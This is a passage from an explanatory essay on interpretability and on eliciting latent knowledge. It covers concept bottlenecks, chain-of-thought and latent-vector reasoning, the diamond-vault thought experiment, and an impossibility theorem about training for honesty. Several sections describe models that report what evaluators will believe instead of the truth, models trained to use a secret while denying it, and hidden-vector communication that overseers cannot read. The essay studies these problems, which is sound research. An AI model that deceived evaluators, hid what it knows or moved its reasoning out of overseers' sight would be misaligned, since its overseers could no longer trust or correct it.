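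Espinosa Zarlenga argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs some leakage. The paper calls leakage benign if it makes up for the missing concepts and stays separate from the part of the representation that people edit. To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a training step that sets all the concepts to their true values and penalises the model if its answer is still wrong. Corrections had no effect on some models with side channels before this change, but did afterwards.

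The change also made the model with the side channel use the concepts much as a leak-free model does. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each model's second stage weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two leak-free models shared when they differed only in their random starting numbers.

These results counter the complaint that corrections stop working once information leaks, but they don't explain why the model chose a species, because the extra 26 percentage points came from 500 numbers that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its answers either, and is much less accurate. That reply is fair if the alternative is a useless model, but less convincing if the side channel contains a misleading cue, such as the direction of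 the X-ray beam in the models that predicted race. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this concern is legitimate and doesn't try to rebut it, arguing that all neural networks have the problem.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose penalizing a model during training for relying on the side channel. The designer can then decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

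Another popular design gives each concept a whole vector instead of a single number. This improves accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it may make the model less interpretable than a plain bottleneck, because a vector can leak more information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each once, and found that the vector design leaked almost twice as much about the answer as the plain one (0.098 against 0.052). The design with the lowest score, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the concepts also affect the answer.

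### Bottlenecks for language models

Language models write about too many subjects for a list of 22 concepts to be useful. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes some earlier versions in which a language model proposes the concepts for one task, such as sorting reviews. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. The bottleneck sits just before the model's output. Each candidate word's score is an exact sum of contributions, so a reader can see how much each concept added.

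Madsen and colleagues report that the bottleneck reduced performance slightly, and that this reduction did not grow as they increased training compute a thousandfold. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is much better than the bird models, but Steerling-8B has a far longer list of concepts and a channel for whatever the list doesn't cover. The company trains that channel to hold different information from the named concepts. If Steerling-8B has any machine-only concepts, they are probably in that channel. The design allows such concepts but separates them from the human ones.

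Basu and colleagues tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave the model descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. Among the 132 urgent cases that a doctor had written for the test, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of emergency and changed their values. The best fixed setting they tried corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 cases it had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, which was not significantly different from the result with the chosen concepts.

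This is a bad result for a model whose main selling point is that people can correct it. But the researchers used statistics to choose the concepts and changed 20 at once, whereas a doctor would change one that was visibly wrong. They also describe the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built its list from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so the list may lack concepts needed for triage.

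In Gated Concept Adapters, the model learns its own concept dimensions instead of using a human list, and engineers can inspect these dimensions at several layers. This may make the model easier to audit, but it no longer limits the model to concepts people have.

### Detecting that a concept is missing

An incomplete list of concepts makes a model less accurate or leads to leakage, so designers need a way to tell when a concept is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for contradictions among the concepts already on the list. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. Moving towards one pole has always meant moving away from the other. Then a traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. The missing concept is depth, and without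 it the two distances seem to contradict each other.

To look for such contradictions in a model, the researchers compare the directions of its named concepts with those of unlabelled features from a sparse autoencoder. They count two directions as similar if a step along either pushes the answer the same way. For directions q and d, they start from the average over many inputs of

p(1 − p) × (q · g) × (d · g).

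Here p is the probability of "yes" given by an ordinary model without a bottleneck, and g is the gradient, which gives the effect of each number in the representation on that model's score. So q · g is the effect of a small step along q. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where the prediction is least certain. The researchers then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Two named concepts and an unlabelled feature are frustrated if their three pairwise similarities multiply to a negative number. Suppose the named concepts have similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 with the feature. Since both are negative, one would expect the concepts to have a positive similarity with each other, but it is −0.3. The product of all three is −0.09, so the triple is frustrated. The pair's frustration score is the product of their similarities with the feature, 0.3, or higher if another feature gives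 a stronger contradiction.

In a simplified setting, where all the concepts follow bell curves and combine by addition, the researchers also prove how well a model can do with the known concepts alone:

best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(S/N).

The variation behind the answer splits into S, the part that the known concepts can predict, and N, the part they can't. If the two are equal, the best accuracy possible using only the known concepts is 75%. If S is three times N, it is 83%. A missing concept that contradicts the known ones can make S smaller. In 600 simulated datasets, such a concept lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models, while ordinary models did equally well whether the missing concept contradicted the known ones or reinforced them.

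The team then tried two real tasks, spotting sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns. In the headline task, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strong feeling goes with both, so the three concepts form a frustrated triple. In both tasks, the score for the first two concepts was higher when the researchers left the third off the list, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

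The researchers knew the missing concept in each case because they had removed it. With a real gap, the score would show which feature causes the contradiction, but someone would still have to work out what that feature means. The method can also miss gaps. A missing concept unrelated to the listed ones causes no contradiction, however much its absence reduces accuracy. And if g is the same for every input, as in a purely linear model, the product of the three similarities can never be negative.

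### Training on human similarity judgements

Engineers can also retrain a model, without changing its design, so that it groups things more as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with image models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. These models capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images shared a colour, texture or background.

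The researchers started with a dataset in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Human judgements are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed to retrain large models, so the researchers first built a teacher model to imitate them. They took a large image model and fitted a linear adjustment to its representations to reproduce people's choices and how unsure people were. The teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The maximum possible for any model was about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another.

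The team then sorted the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, into clusters, and repeatedly drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each set of three, the teacher estimated how likely each pair was to be the closest, and the team trained other models to match these estimates. Suppose a model's similarity scores are 2 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and leaf. Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives each pair's chance of being the closest, which is 67%, 24% and 9%. If the teacher's figure for lizard and dog is 80%, training adjusts the model's representations to bring its percentages closer to the teacher's. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its original state.

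To check the results, the team collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets drawn from broadly different categories, the models' choices matched the majority's 36 to 57% of the time before retraining and 66 to 69% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%, and a typical participant matched the majority 62% of the time. The retrained models were also more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons that required learning a category from a single picture, and their accuracy on a set of photographs chosen to fool models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

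So training a model on human judgements can improve it, at least on everyday objects, which people understand very well. The retina is a harder case, because if specialists see no difference between men's and women's retinas, training on their judgements could teach a model to ignore the difference it had found. The method also doesn't produce a list of concepts that people can inspect or correct, and the retrained model may still use other concepts that people lack. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the preprint that human judgements vary between cultures and contain flaws, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

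### Reasoning in words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This keeps part of the reasoning in human terms without anyone having to list the concepts.

Some of a model's reasoning has to pass through the text it writes. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on the activations behind earlier ones, but information still only moves upwards. Suppose a model has four layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has ten steps that must happen in order, the model has to write something down after the fourth step and again after the eighth. A real model has many more layers, so it can do more without writing, but it will still have to write something down if the argument is long enough.

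Madsen and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason that is unrelated to how the model computed its answer. Models can also plan without writing the plan down, as Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do with the rhyme in its couplet. A chain of thought is therefore most informative when a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing out its steps.

Even this much depends on the model having to write words. Some researchers now let models reason in hidden vectors, for example by feeding the last layer's activations straight back in as the next input, without choosing a word in between. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, survey this fast-growing field. They argue that written reasoning is wasteful, since it can take thousands of tokens and most of them serve grammar and flow. By an estimate that Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite in *Enabling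 Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden vector about 40,000. (That is the vector's capacity, and a model may use only a little of it.)

Du and colleagues had one model plan simulated household chores and another carry them out. In one version, the planner passed on its hidden vectors instead of a written plan. With a 7-billion-parameter model and familiar kinds of chore, the second model succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.1% for a model trained on written plans. On a mathematics benchmark, the written version scored higher overall (38.4% against 36.9%), though the vectors did slightly better on the hardest problems. Compressing the plans to as few as eight vectors made communication up to 24 times faster, and performance remained competitive.

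In these small models, hidden vectors hardly improve accuracy, so their main advantage is speed. The disadvantage to an overseer is much greater. Someone reading a written plan can stop it before the second model acts. With vectors, they would need a verbalizer, whose descriptions often contain false details. The models also would not have to break a problem into steps that people have words for.

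### Giving up discoveries

Critics can point out that limiting a model to human concepts throws away what made it valuable. A chess program limited to Stockfish's concepts might never represent the reason AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first, and a model limited to the list of annotated protein properties might never find molecule 417. If a model has learned something useful that people don't know, a bottleneck either blocks that information or pushes it into a side channel.

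One reply is that most decisions don't require a new discovery. A hospital can treat knee patients consistently using findings that surgeons already record. People can also use one model to make discoveries and another to make decisions. If Goodfire's result on Alzheimer's disease holds up, doctors could use the simple classifier based on fragment length and keep the opaque one for research.

The list of concepts can also grow. Once biologists learn to recognise feature 2306, they can add it to the bottleneck, and frustration scores might help them find the next concept to add. This policy lets models act on a new concept only after people have understood it. The delay could be long, and the loss is permanent if nobody ever learns the concept.

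### Human words with other meanings

A more troubling objection is that a model may keep the names of human concepts but use them to encode something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that had to predict whether a person in a picture was male. It encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which no reader would guess from the label.

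This can happen even without leakage. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still gave values for it. The training data may be partly responsible. Bogani and colleagues point out that the labels in the bird dataset used in most of this research apply to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped chest". A model that learns from such labels will use "striped chest" to mean "the sort of bird that has a striped chest". People can understand this meaning once they know about it, but a user who corrects the model based on whether a striped chest is visible in the picture will be correcting the wrong thing.

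Researchers can test whether a model has altered the meanings of its concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes predicting the answer from only the concepts least related to it, once with their true values and once with the model's. If the model's values work better, they contain extra information. Covering part of an image is another good test. Training the stages separately also means that the first stage gets no reward for encoding the answer in a concept.

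These defences don't carry over well to written reasoning. No label specifies what each sentence in a chain of thought should mean, and training that rewards only the final answer acts much like a very low λ in a bottleneck. The odd effect of the word "lack" shows that models can attach meanings to ordinary words that people don't share. A partial test is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model still reaches the same answer. If it doesn't, the answer probably depended on something in the exact wording beyond its ordinary meaning.

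### Where the cost is worth paying

A strict bottleneck makes most sense when the known concepts are nearly enough for the task, people can easily judge whether each one is present, and a wrong decision is hard to undo. The case of the knee patients may well meet all three conditions. Bogani and colleagues add that users should find the task hard enough to want help and must be willing to change the concepts. A hospital could encourage doctors to do so by asking them to confirm each finding before the model gives its recommendation.

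The snake venom laboratory has much less reason to accept the constraint. The known properties may be far from sufficient, and the researchers can test whether a molecule neutralises venom without knowing why the model chose it.

In the cancer example, the leaky model treats everyone correctly and the strict one fails a quarter of the patients, so insisting on the original list of concepts would be hard to defend. But the leak works only as long as the faint trace in the image remains a reliable sign, and it makes the model err when a doctor honestly corrects it. It would be better to scan the patient's body and add "has spread" to the list, so that even a strict model can treat all four patients correctly.

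## Getting a model to answer questions in human terms

A hospital deciding whether to give a patient molecule 417 needs to know whether the molecule will neutralise the venom and whether the patient will survive the treatment. It can decide this without knowing what feature 2306 means. If the model can answer such questions truthfully, nobody has to learn its concepts, and engineers don't have to restrict it to human ones.

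A model can only report what it has learned. A model trained to score how tightly proteins bind to a toxin may represent nothing about a patient's kidneys, in which case no method of questioning can extract an answer about them. The problem is harder when a model does represent the answer but people can't check whether the model is reporting it.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The name means getting a model to report what it knows about things that people can't observe ("latent" means hidden). In the example, a vault protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate.

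An AI system runs the vault. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. People can't follow most of the plans, so they judge each one only by its predicted video. If one plan locks the door before a thief gets in and another lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, both videos might end with what looks like a diamond on its pedestal.

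The predictor has to account for the fake to predict the second video correctly, so its calculations must somewhere contain the information that the diamond is gone. The owner could install more cameras, but a sufficiently clever plan might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues also don't want people to depend on an arms race against their own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter doesn't have to explain how the theft worked, because a "no" is enough to reject the plan.

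The proposal deliberately covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. The reporter may attribute everything else to chance. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions until later. For example, molecule 417 might have a side effect so strange that no doctor would think to ask about it. If that side effect eventually made a patient ill, a truthful answer to "Will she be well in ten years?" would still reveal the danger, provided the model could predict that far ahead.

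### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it questions that people can answer with confidence and reward correct answers, in the hope that it will also answer harder questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would earn the same reward in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents as true and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

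| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can judge the first two cases, and the reporters give the same answers in both and earn the same reward. The reporters differ in the third case, where people would give the wrong answer. If someone included that case in the training data and mistakenly labelled it "yes", the human simulator would score higher than the direct translator. If training produces a human simulator, the owner is no better off than with the video alone, because the search can still choose a plan that fools people.

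Better training data would expose a simple human simulator but not a thorough one. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to trick the others, and then labels the case truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will make mistakes on these cases, but one that checks for every trick a person could think of will still get everything right in training. It will fail only when a plan uses something that no person understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

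People could also use AI assistants to learn more science and then label harder cases. This is much like teaching people the machine's concepts, and it may be too slow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. If so, the predictor could always be ahead of what people have had time to learn, and a human simulator could give wrong answers that people don't yet know enough to catch.

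### When the model has no variable for the diamond

The predictor may have no variable that means "the diamond is in the room", which would make direct translation harder. Ontology mismatch is the lack of a simple correspondence between a model's concepts and the human concepts used to question it.

In a mild case, the predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. A short program can translate the predictor's variables into the person's terms by finding the point that contains the diamond and checking which of the three places that point is in.

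A predictor might instead forecast what crowds do from principles of sociology that don't involve what any individual wants. Getting it to answer a question about one person's wishes would be much harder. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a person wouldn't recognize parts of the calculation as concepts at all. A translation must exist under certain mathematical conditions, but a trained network may not meet them.

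It may be unclear what a truthful answer would be. Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the model's description stays the same for that long. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at what the person's concept explains. "It is the same chair" explains why the chair looks as it did before. The model should answer yes if nothing unusual happened, and no if somebody replaced the chair with a copy chosen to look identical.

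The same approach works to some extent even when the human concept is mistaken. People who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, might ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. If the guests caught a virus, the best answer is yes, because the virus causes the pattern of illness these people attribute to miasma. If somebody poisoned the guests, the answer is no.

### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

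Researchers first studied this problem in a machine that has to translate between concepts for its own use. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that adopts a better ontology than the one its programmers used to define its goal. For example, they might have told it to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its goal would then no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

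People go through something similar. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and has to find a new basis for doing so.

De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the world and leave the goal alone. Let U be the goal, a function that gives each state in the old ontology a value. Let φ (phi) be a map that takes each state s in the new ontology to a state in the old one. The agent can then score the new state as

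U(φ(s)).

If φ is uncertain which old state to choose, it divides its probability among several, and the agent takes the average of their values.

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets each model reproduce the other's behavior. If you translate a state from the new model into the old one, take an action there, and translate the result back, you should get roughly what the new model would have predicted. The two models should also agree as closely as possible about what the agent's sensors will show.

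De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first models the corridor as four squares, then discovers that there are five. A computer search found a map that matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. Under this map, only the new right-hand end has a value of 1, as one would hope. But de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for a large ontology.

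It also has trouble with the diamond. Suppose the old ontology has only two states, "in the room", which is worth 1, and "gone", which is worth 0. The new ontology adds a state in which the camera has been hacked. Two maps fit everything that has happened so far:

| State in the new ontology | Seen before? | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | Yes | In the room (1) | In the room (1) |
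| Diamond gone, camera working | Yes | Gone (0) | Gone (0) |
| Diamond gone, camera showing an old picture | No | Gone (0) | In the room (1) |

Map A gives the state with the hacked camera the value the owner would want. An agent that uses map B gives that state the same value as one where the diamond is present.

Christiano and colleagues point out that de Blanc's criterion would choose map B, because it looks for the old state that produces the same observations. Say the camera shows the expected picture 99% of the time. Map A translates the hacked state as "gone", which implies a 1% chance of seeing a diamond when the real chance is 99%. De Blanc measures such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is

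0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5.

Map B has an error of zero. If the agent can only wait and watch, nothing else in the criterion favours map A.

A scale under the pedestal would help, since the thief has not tampered with it. Map A would then be wrong about the camera and map B equally wrong about the scale, so they would tie. With a third sensor that works properly, map A would win. In this example, the criterion favors the map that matches the most sensors, so it will choose the wrong map if the thief tampers with most of them. De Blanc wanted to avoid goals based on a signal that the agent could manipulate, but the map can bring that problem back.

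### The impossibility theorem

The corridor and the hacked camera both involve a change of ontology. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that a problem exists even when the model and the people questioning it use exactly the same variables. It proves that no training strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the training feedback is correct.

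They call an answer truthful if it is right, and honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman and repeats his one mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. If a model is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses will be right, so an honest answer will also be a truthful one. It therefore seems reasonable to train for honesty by rewarding true answers. The theorem shows how this can fail when four premises hold:

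| Premise | In the vault |
|---|---|
| The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess about the truth | People reward the answer they believe after watching the video |
| The evaluator is never wrong in training | Every theft in training is clumsy enough to see |
| The evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training | A thief leaves a perfect fake |
| Training has no preference among models that do equally well in training | Nothing favours the direct translator over the human simulator |

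The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so a model that says what is true and a model that says what the evaluator will believe give the same answers and earn full reward. Training may therefore produce the second model, which will give a false answer as soon as it meets a situation that fools the evaluator.

The theorem shows that training *may* produce such a model, but not how likely this is. A method that produced honest models 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. The same difficulty arises in training for things other than honesty. A network trained to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs has no guarantee of working at night, though such networks often cope well with new conditions. People can test that network on photographs taken at night, but they have no similar test for a fake that nobody can detect.

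Friedl and colleagues also prove a more discouraging result that may matter more in practice. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the model can learn to predict them, then every model that performs perfectly, in training and beyond, gives whatever answer the evaluator will believe is correct. For example, if people always mistake a certain reflection for the diamond, a model gets the highest reward by calling the reflection the diamond. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the model can't predict them. Human feedback surely contains some predictable mistakes, but the proof requires a model to earn the maximum reward in every situation, and real models don't.

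Both results assume that the model and the evaluator share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so they don't address ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the model's representation of the world. A map like de Blanc's could define an honest answer, but someone would have to show that the map was the right one.

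### Giving training a preference

The theorem stops applying if something in training favors the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training favor it, and tried to find a case in which each would fail.

One simple idea is to penalise complex reporters. A reporter that simulates a human has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while one that translates needs only to find each human concept in the predictor. If the simulator takes a million numbers to specify and the translator takes 200,000, a penalty on size will favour the translator. But if the predictor becomes much larger and its concepts less familiar, the translator might need five million numbers. The simulator would still need only a million, because the way people reason has not changed, so the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

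Penalising the time a reporter takes has a similar weakness, although the translator can save work by reusing what the predictor has already calculated. A cleverer idea is to reward the reporter for relying on early steps of the prediction. The predictor must work out that the diamond has gone before it can work out what the camera will show, so a translator should be able to answer sooner than a reporter that predicts what people will notice. This fails if the thief hacks the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor can then work out that people will notice nothing before it can work out whether the diamond will stay.

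One could also compare the reporter's answers in similar situations. If it reports tampering when a wire is visible and denies it when the same wire is just out of view, it is probably simulating a viewer. But a more sophisticated simulator could predict which checks people will make and keep its answers consistent.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way to create a preference against human simulators. If two situations look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, a human simulator must give the same answer in both. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ, without anyone needing to know which answer is right. This could also reward a reporter whose answers depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather outside, so it would have to be combined with other tests.

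The theorem does not apply to any of these methods, because they no longer treat every successful model as equally good. However, none of them is guaranteed to work. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to methods that use a model's internal representations. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest that interpretability methods could provide feedback. Experiments show that such methods can find information a model doesn't give in its answers.

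*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often recover the correct answer from the activations, regardless of the model's output.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. It did better when it could use a sparse autoencoder or the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were about to become words. In the best method, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply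 and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without anyone looking inside the model.

These models could already state their secrets because the secrets were familiar facts. Writing the start of a reply wouldn't help with a human simulator, which has only learned to say what people would believe. The researchers also knew the answers in these experiments, so they could tell when they had succeeded.

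A probe has the original problem in the vault example. People would train it on cases they can judge, and in all of those, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both true or both false, so the probe could learn to detect either one. *MechELK* (2026) adds a causal test, which checks that a feature affects the model's output as well as matching the right answers. This reduced false positives by 34% compared with ordinary probing. The test can rule out features the model doesn't use, but it wouldn't rule out "the camera shows a diamond", because a model that predicts video uses what the camera will show.

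Christiano and colleagues accept that the problem would be fairly simple if a single neuron stood for the diamond, because researchers could check how that neuron relates to others. They expect trouble when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated combination of a model's activations. A flexible enough tool might then construct the concept from scratch instead of finding it in the model. Internal evidence therefore offers a way around the theorem, but it helps least when a model's concepts differ most from ours. A verbalizer that turns activations into English has the same difficulty.

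### Training with a description of the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) aims to use a model's tendency to say what its evaluator wants. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who will judge the answer, including their flaws. After training, the prompt describes a much better evaluator than any in the training prompts. If the model has learned to fit its answers to the description, it should now give the answer an ideal evaluator would approve, and an evaluator who knows everything will approve only the truth.

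In their first experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on political writing from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with no neutral writing included. They then asked the model to write for an unbiased evaluator and tested whether it treated opposing views equally well.

| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
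| Biased writing, no description of the evaluator | 49.8% |
| Biased writing, descriptions assigned at random | 49.4% |
| Biased writing, correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| None of this training | 82.0% |

The correct descriptions therefore undid a little under half of the damage from the biased writing. One Claude model graded the answers and another had written the training texts, so some of the improvement may reflect higher scores for a related model's style. Harris and colleagues call the result directional for that reason.

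The second experiment comes closer to the problem of the human simulator. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. During training it also earned a reward for accepting wrong answers, and the prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, from 33 to 100%. When the researchers set this figure to 0%, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these statements in the prompt. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the other model. These figures are averages over nine runs, and the method worked well in six of them and failed in the other three.

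The step from training to test was also quite small. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator, so honesty already earned more points at any setting below about 67%. Training had often rewarded the model for honesty with sceptical evaluators, and the model only had to continue that pattern to 0%. In the vault, no evaluator in training can detect a perfect fake, so there is no such pattern to continue.

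The theorem still applies to this method because the feedback depends only on the model's answers. The method may make honesty more likely but can't guarantee it. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might ignore a description of an evaluator who couldn't exist and keep tailoring its answers to the people it predicts will read them. They are unsure how serious this problem is.

They also give a reason to think that ordinary training may already favour honesty, if the truth is a simpler pattern than people's beliefs about it. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and in earlier experiments strong models trained on the answers of weaker ones avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' objection to penalising complexity applies here too, since the truth may be simple to state in the model's concepts but very complicated to translate into ours.

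### Letting the reporter decline to answer

Some researchers doubt that any automatic method could translate a model's concepts into human ones with a guarantee of safety. Suppose a method learns from cases people can judge and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't judge. Someone could add that case to the training data and run the method again. If this always worked, repeating it would eventually produce a reporter that answers every question correctly in any situation.

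Suppose a robot surgeon proposes to turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. A reporter would need to know what people care about in dogs and diamonds to recognize that the reversal matters for "Is the dog healthy?" but not for "Is the diamond in the vault?" It is hard to see where that knowledge would come from, since the training data contained only plain factual questions.

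The argument is suggestive but not a proof. Repeating a method doesn't create information that wasn't in the data or the model, and the process might go on forever without reaching the difficult cases. For example, each round could add essays with one more blank space at the end, and teach the reporter only to ignore blank spaces. Small errors would also build up. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake after 100 rounds would be 63%.

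The argument also requires more than the narrow proposal does. A reporter for the vault needn't determine what counts as a healthy dog, or whether a diamond ground to dust is still a diamond. It can label such cases unclear, and the system can then choose only plans that get a definite "yes".

Another response to the theorem is to let the model decline to answer, since the theorem assumes that it always gives an answer. Suppose the owner could train many reporters that all do perfectly on the cases people can judge, and accepted a plan only if every one of them said the diamond was safe. As long as one was a direct translator, the owner would never accept a plan that perfectly faked the diamond's safety, even without knowing which reporter was the translator. But a great many reporters fit the same training data, and the more of them the owner consults, the more often one will object to a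 safe plan. With too many reporters, the owner might never accept any plan, but a smaller group may not include a direct translator.

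## Checking results without understanding the reasoning

People already rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Patients could benefit from both drugs because doctors could see the results. The snake venom laboratory could also use molecule 417 without an explanation, as long as someone could check that it works and does no harm.

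How much protection this gives depends on what people can check, and every kind of check still requires them to understand something.

### Testing outcomes

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or another treatment, then compare how the two groups fare. They can do this without knowing how the drug works in the body, as long as they agree on what to measure, such as whether a patient is still alive after a month.

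The number of patients limits what a trial can show. Suppose a treatment fails with probability p, independently for each patient. The chance of no failures among n patients is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance that 299 patients in a row all do well is just under 5%. A trial with about 300 patients and no failures therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For rare failures, the number needed is roughly 3/p, and a single failure raises it by more than half:

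| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Researchers can test a chess program over three million games, but they have to decide whether a snakebite drug is safe after treating far fewer patients. If molecule 417 killed one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 people would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deaths. Doctors might then give it to a million people, about a thousand of whom would die from it. If the deaths were from something common, such as heart attacks, researchers would have to compare very large groups of patients to show that the drug was responsible.

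A trial of any size can miss harm that appears after it ends. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth would have missed this, even with a million women. Knowing how a drug works can suggest which harms to look for before anyone has suffered them.

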